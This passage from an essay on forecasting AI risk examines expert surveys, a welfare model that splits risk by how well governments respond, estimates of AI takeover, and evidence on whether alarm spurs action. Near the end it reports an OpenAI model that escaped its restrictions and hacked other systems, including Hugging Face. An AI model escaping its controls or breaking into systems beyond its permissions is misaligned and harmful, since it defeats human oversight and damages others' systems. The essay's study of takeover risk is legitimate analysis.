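The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to get around this by rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say about distant events. This gives forecasters a reason to think carefully, but it can also reward them for making the same mistake as the others.

Experts' short-term forecasts suggest that they have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

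In 2025, experts also estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of them put it at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so AI solved one about fourteen years before 2040. If experts are also underestimating how soon AI will be able to cause a catastrophe, their figures for 2030 and 2050 are probably too low. But knowing how quickly AI will improve isn't enough to predict whether anyone will lose control of it.

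Experts may also underestimate how quickly governments will act. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count as restricting a first release because the models were already out, but the government acted much faster than most forecasters seem to have expected.

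Experts on the panel also spent little time on these forecasts, taking a median of 44 minutes to complete each of the first three surveys, which contained many questions. That is enough time to write down a considered opinion, but not to work through the arguments about alignment, war, and recovery after a collapse. The surveys are most useful for showing how seriously informed people take a risk and how much they disagree, but we can't use them to determine whether the true probability is 2% or 10%.

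### How low and high figures can both be right

A forecast of mass death doesn't count outcomes in which people lose control of the future without mass death. A forecaster could therefore give both medians, 5% for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 and 25% for extinction or disempowerment, without contradicting herself. She might divide the 5 percentage points into 1 for extinction, 1 for permanent AI rule over the survivors, and 3 for eventual recovery. If she also saw a 23% chance that people would permanently lose control without any catastrophe, her total for extinction or disempowerment would be 1 + 1 + 23 = 25%.

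One person at the February summit put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. In Christiano's estimates, most people survive a large share of the failures.

However, different definitions explain only part of the gap. The 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for extinction and permanent disempowerment combined, so a typical researcher did not think either was very likely. The safety leaders gave 25% for nearly the same outcome. Most of that difference must come from who answered, when they answered, and the safety leaders' inclusion of other causes.

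The February respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist now were gone. Another counted only futures that preserved few or none of our values. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives today. Someone who thinks kind and permanent AI rule is 20% likely could therefore add 20 percentage points to their answer or none, depending on whether they count such rule as disempowerment.

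## How does expected failure to act together change forecasts of long-run welfare?

Two forecasters who agree on what counts as failure could still give very different forecasts, because one expects companies and governments to act together in time and the other doesn't. A poor collective response makes permanent failure more likely. It can also make the futures in which humanity survives worse, for example if countries that never learned to cooperate divide up space by force.

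### Splitting the forecast by response

A forecaster can make this assumption visible by answering each question twice, once for a world with a good response and once for a world with a poor one. If p is the chance of a good response, then

P(permanent failure) = p × F(good) + (1 − p) × F(poor)

where F is the chance of permanent failure under each response. If V is the value given survival, as a share of the best feasible future, and a permanent failure is worth nothing, then

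expected value = p × [1 − F(good)] × V(good) + (1 − p) × [1 − F(poor)] × V(poor)

The numbers below are invented.

| | Good response | Poor response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of permanent failure | 5% | 40% |
| Value if there is no permanent failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected value | 0.475 | 0.12 |

If a good response is 70% likely, the chance of permanent failure is 15.5% and the expected value is about 0.37. Suppose the forecaster loses faith in governments and lowers the chance of a good response to 30%, without changing her mind about how hard AI is to align or how easily a dictator could use it. The chance of permanent failure rises to 29.5%, and the expected value falls by almost 40%, to about 0.23.

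Only about half of that fall comes from the higher risk of failure. If surviving futures were worth 0.5 regardless of the response, the expected value would fall from 0.42 to 0.35. The rest comes from the lower value of surviving futures after a poor response. In MacAskill's terms, the chance of survival falls from 84.5% to 70.5%, and the value given survival falls from about 0.44 to 0.32.

If the average permanent failure were worse than extinction, at −0.2, the expected value would fall from 0.34 to 0.17.

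The worlds in the two columns may also differ in more than the response. Governments might cooperate mainly when relations between them are already good, and such a world would be safer anyway. Better cooperation alone would then cut the risk by less than the table suggests. The table could also understate the effect of cooperation. If governments cooperate only after AI has done something terrifying, good responses will be most common in the most dangerous worlds, just as patients in intensive care die more often than other patients even though the care helps them.

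### A real forecast of this kind

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover under different levels of effort to prevent it. His estimates ranged from 7%, if strong international cooperation gives researchers about ten years to work on safety while AI advances slowly, to 75%, if almost nobody makes a serious effort.

Between these extremes, the US government might secure one to three years for safety work, or a leading company might use its lead of two to nine months for it. In a still weaker response, a small team inside a company would work with limited computing power. Greenblatt concluded that people should mostly work on improving the company-led responses. The most desirable response may therefore not be the best one to work towards if it is unlikely to happen.

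His figures imply that moving 10 percentage points of probability from almost no effort to strong cooperation would lower the risk of takeover by nearly 7 points. They cover only takeover, so they provide little evidence about whether cooperation would also improve futures in which humanity survives.

Greenblatt discussed those futures with his colleague Buck Shlegeris in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. He put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI at about 35%, and the chance of any catastrophic failure, including a disastrous seizure of power by people, at about 50%. He guessed that even if people kept control and countries about as democratic as France held most of the resources in space, humanity would get only 10 or 20% of the achievable value. If every future without a catastrophic failure were like that, the expected value of the future would be 5 to 10% of the achievable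 value, before subtracting anything for futures full of suffering.

Cooperation might not raise that 10 or 20% by much. Shlegeris has become gloomier partly from thinking about what different countries would want. He doesn't much like what he expects them to ask for, and many will get much of it unless a war disempowers some of them. He thinks this is probably still better than the war. But a treaty that prevented disaster by giving every government a permanent veto could still lead to a future of low value.

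Greenblatt gave an example of how the two can conflict. A world with a 5% risk of takeover and a future worth 10% if takeover is avoided has an expected value of 9.5%. A world with an 80% risk and a future worth 50% if takeover is avoided has an expected value of 10%. The second is slightly higher, but he thought choosing it would be an awful trade. People who care about more than expected value, such as whether those alive today would consent to the gamble, have good reason to refuse it.

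### What experts expect from modest effort

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study comparing more and less effort. It is the full report of the MIT survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025.

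The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, though each rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause in the five years to 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

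Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations, only five did, but all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

| Chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralised power | 18% | 11% |
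| Competition between developers or countries | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |

Environmental harm and inequality were the other two risks that stayed above 10%. The experts evidently thought modest effort would help a great deal but would not make any of these risks small.

Competition shows the largest proportional fall, partly because of how the question was framed. A race is dangerous because it stops companies and governments from taking sensible precautions, but this scenario assumes they take them. The experts were therefore judging what would happen once people had overcome much of the problem, not how likely that was.

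Just over a million deaths was enough for an event to count as "catastrophic". Covid-19 killed about fifteen times that many people, and civilisation survived. A global catastrophe, with over 800 million deaths, would kill at least 800 times as many people as the smallest death toll that qualifies. Saeri and colleagues set their financial threshold at $100 billion after people testing the survey objected to $10 billion, which some AI-related harms may already exceed each year. They acknowledge that the severity levels don't match well across kinds of harm, since a permanent dictatorship might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

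These percentages therefore can't serve as the chance of permanent failure in the welfare model. If one in fifty of the catastrophes from dangerous capabilities led to a permanent loss, the 22% would become about 0.4% and the 12% about 0.2%. Combining all 24 percentages wouldn't work either, because the same event could count under several headings and the experts never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe.

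The study is more useful as evidence about how much effort helps. For the five risks in the table, modest measures cut the chance of catastrophe by about 40 to 60%. The invented example assumes that a good response cuts the chance of failure by almost 90%. If a good response lowered the chance of failure only from 40% to 22%, the forecaster's loss of faith in governments would raise the total risk from about 27% to 35%, a rise of about 7 points instead of 14.

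The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues weren't considering a strong response such as an international slowdown, so the study doesn't contradict Greenblatt's much larger gap. The survey described the measures in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined different ones. The study also didn't test whether any particular measure works. The respondents were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than most people and had no record of accurate forecasting.

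The experts also gave governments, regulators and the companies that build general-purpose AI the most responsibility for acting, but thought that users and the public were the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues worry that governments and developers could fail together if companies under pressure from rivals lobby for weaker rules. This is a reason not to treat regulation and voluntary caution as independent safeguards.

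### Would the effects last?

In the invented example, surviving futures are worth 0.2 after a poor response and 0.5 after a good one. This assumes that the damage from a poor response never fades, but later generations could gradually correct a flaw in how the world handles AI.

If the yearly loss from a flaw halves every h years, the total loss over T years, measured in years of the initial loss, is

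(h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

With h at 50 and T at 1,000, the total is about 72, so a flaw that costs $1 billion in its first year and fades at this rate would cost about $72 billion over a millennium, while a permanent one would cost $1,000 billion. The fading flaw would need a half-life of about 435 years to do half as much damage as the permanent one.

The welfare forecast changes considerably if the gap between 0.2 and 0.5 fades over time. If the gap halved every 50 years, surviving futures after a poor response would average about 0.48 over the millennium. Cutting the chance of a good response from 70% to 30% would then lower the expected value from 0.42 to 0.34. The remaining fall would come almost entirely from the higher risk of permanent failure.

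**The case for fading** starts from history. Most decisions made a thousand years ago have left no effect that anyone could have predicted, and G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody would guide a choice by a forecast reaching beyond a few centuries. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modeled this doubt in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is roughly the view that what we should do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future.

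The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health work in developing countries would give people an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life, while pandemic research might prevent an existential catastrophe. The research does far more good if its effect lasts, but later events could cancel that effect, such as another disaster that destroys the civilisation the research had saved. Tarsney multiplies the value at stake in each future year by the chance that nothing has yet cancelled the effect, and adds up the results. A half-life of 50 years, meaning that this chance halves every 50 years, corresponds to about a 1.4% chance of cancellation each year.

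The value at stake may also grow. If civilisation doubled in value every 50 years while the effect halved, the loss would be the same every year. Tarsney concluded in a talk of the same name that longtermism mostly survives the challenge. But that conclusion may depend heavily on very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and many people doubt that such probabilities should guide their choices.

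Even a modest chance that a flaw is permanent can account for most of its expected harm. Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of being permanent, and otherwise its harm halves every 50 years. Its expected harm over a millennium equals 165 years of the flaw at its initial severity, and 100 of those years come from the permanent case. Over a million years, the permanent case accounts for almost all of the expected harm.

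**The case for lasting effects** is that AI could end the conditions that made earlier effects fade. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. New technology has repeatedly upset old ways of life, but that would stop once people had discovered nearly everything they could. Death has also removed rulers and their ideas, but in the future death might no longer do this.

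People might also become able to make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and social pressure might push others to make some of their political views unshakeable. If such people also lived for thousands of years and kept their power, a choice made during a decade of excitement could last as long as they did. Parents who could choose their children's values might end the slow change in values that happens as each generation questions the last.

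An event can have lasting effects even if other things change later. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after superintelligence. Either country's government might change greatly over time, but which country won could still affect what people should expect from the distant future. He also thinks the American founders might turn out to have shaped the very long run, if the United States leads the transition and builds AI-enforced institutions based on their liberal values.

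He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If someone now gives even odds to a worthless future and the best feasible one, a reduction of a third would be like finding, by 2100, that one of the two had become roughly 79% likely.

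MacAskill also challenges people who think only extinction has lasting effects. If humans died out but most other mammals didn't, he thinks it more likely than not that another intelligent species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Those estimates leave only about a one-in-four chance that our region would stay empty, so the long-run effects of extinction could partly fade too. There would probably still be a civilisation after an AI takeover, so calling the takeover a long-run disaster requires a judgement about which civilisation is better. Someone willing to make that judgement can't dismiss every other comparison between civilisations as hopeless.

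This is a good answer to the claim that only extinction has lasting effects, but it is less convincing about which early choices would make the future better. Immortality would surely shape the future, but it could preserve wise leaders as well as cruel ones. A poor collective response more clearly makes the future worse when it leads to dictatorship or a takeover by misaligned AI. The effects of lesser failures, such as a few lost years of safety research or an unfair trade agreement, are much more likely to fade unless they determine who holds power at the critical time.

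### Counting a poor response twice

A forecast may already include doubts about the response. The forecaster in the example assumed a 30% chance of a poor response when she estimated the risk at 15.5%. A reader who thinks governments are far too divided to respond well should raise her estimate, say to 25%, only if he thinks a poor response is more likely or more dangerous than she assumed.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. He assumed that people would recognise the dangers and make serious efforts to reduce them, and he thought the risk would be about twice as high if they carried on as usual. Someone who expects no improvement should therefore use a figure nearer to one in three. Expecting a strong response isn't a reason to go below one in six, because Ord's estimate already allows for one.

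Raising the risk estimates in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* to account for weak governments would be the opposite mistake, because it would count that weakness twice. The organisers told the Harvard audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are already closer to F(poor) than to an overall forecast.

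### Today's politics may not last

A forecast for 2100 should not assume that the politics of December 2026 will last, since the leading proposals in Congress already looked very different from those in June.

Public opinion is also still forming. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, set out to explain why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Democrats and Republicans could therefore still take up the same cause, or each could oppose whatever the other supports. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and only 21% supported them. Among people with jobs, 41% worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI, including half of Democrats and about a third of Republicans. Anger about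 electricity bills or jobs could lead to rules that also slow the most dangerous AI, but the rules could equally leave it unaffected.

How much these changes matter depends on how soon the danger comes. If every four-year presidential term had a 20% chance of bringing an adequate American response, the chance of getting one within three terms would be about 49%. Someone who expects superintelligence within two years can't wait for the next election, so their forecast depends far more on today's politicians.

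### Forecasts that change what they predict

Schubert's point that a warning can prove false because people heed it also applies to AI forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* described a rapid and alarming path to superintelligence. In 2026 he presented a plan "to change the ending", a phrase from the title of an 80,000 Hours interview. The plan includes a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. If the earlier scenario did not happen because the plan worked, that would not be a simple forecasting error.

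In the invented example, the chance of a good response is 30% before anyone publishes a forecast. Suppose publishing a risk of 29.5% alarmed people enough to raise that chance by 29.5 points, to 59.5%. The true risk would then be 19%. If each point of published risk always raised the chance of a good response by one point, only a forecast of about 22% would stay accurate after publication.

People might instead give up. If each percentage point of published risk cut the chance of a good response by half a point, the 29.5% forecast would be too low, and the accurate one would be about 36%. A forecaster who wants to account for the effect of publishing her forecast therefore has to know whether fear leads people to act or give up.

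### Does alarm lead to action?

Frightening arguments can change what some people believe. At the Harvard event, the median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI rose from about 50% to about 70% among the 89 people who answered both before and after. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

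The audience answered right after hearing the case for alarm, and nobody checked whether they later wrote to a politician or gave money. In another study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read safety articles became only slightly more concerned, and the change was too small to show that the articles had any effect.

Making the danger seem closer may not help either. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI capable of threatening their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that those given the nearest dates were not significantly more alarmed. Menon called such beliefs "stubborn". This is evidence against relying on dates to mobilise people, but a short passage about jobs is a much weaker warning than a real accident.

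A real incident seemed to persuade people in the focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. In July, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei worked fairly well on liberals but failed with conservatives. In August, the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its restrictions and hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

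The evidence is only suggestive. The groups were small, and the August message also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped. The researchers were also looking for messages that would win support for safety rules.

Their July result may matter more for the collective response. People supported six specific policies, such as an emergency "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred the specific policies to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States accepted, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince most voters that disaster is likely.

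Reassurance can also affect support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation. The study was about energy and sustainability, so messages about human survival might have a different effect.

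Climate research offers the best evidence on action that takes effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* compared eleven kinds of message among 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" messages increased willingness to share information on social media the most. But none of the messages made people do more of a task that funded tree planting, and about half made them do less. The effects on beliefs and support for policies were mostly small. Sharing a frightening post takes a few seconds, so it is a poor sign that someone will make a real sacrifice.

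This doesn't prove that frightening people makes them give up, since they may have tired of the task for other reasons. Study results also differ, and *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* calls earlier evidence on the question "mixed and inconclusive". In *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) registered an American experiment on how people see society's long-term future and on climate projections. The experiment is due to run until January 2027.

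None of these studies tested the few hundred executives and officials whose choices matter most. A minister who reads a forecast can order inspections or start negotiations, which an ordinary reader can't do. The evidence is too weak to justify a large correction to a forecast in either direction, and it is an even weaker reason to exaggerate or hide a risk.

Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by publishing a separate risk estimate for each case, such as 5% if governments cooperate and 40% if they don't. These estimates can remain accurate even if governments decide to cooperate because of them. Unlike a single figure of 29.5%, they also show how much people's efforts could achieve.
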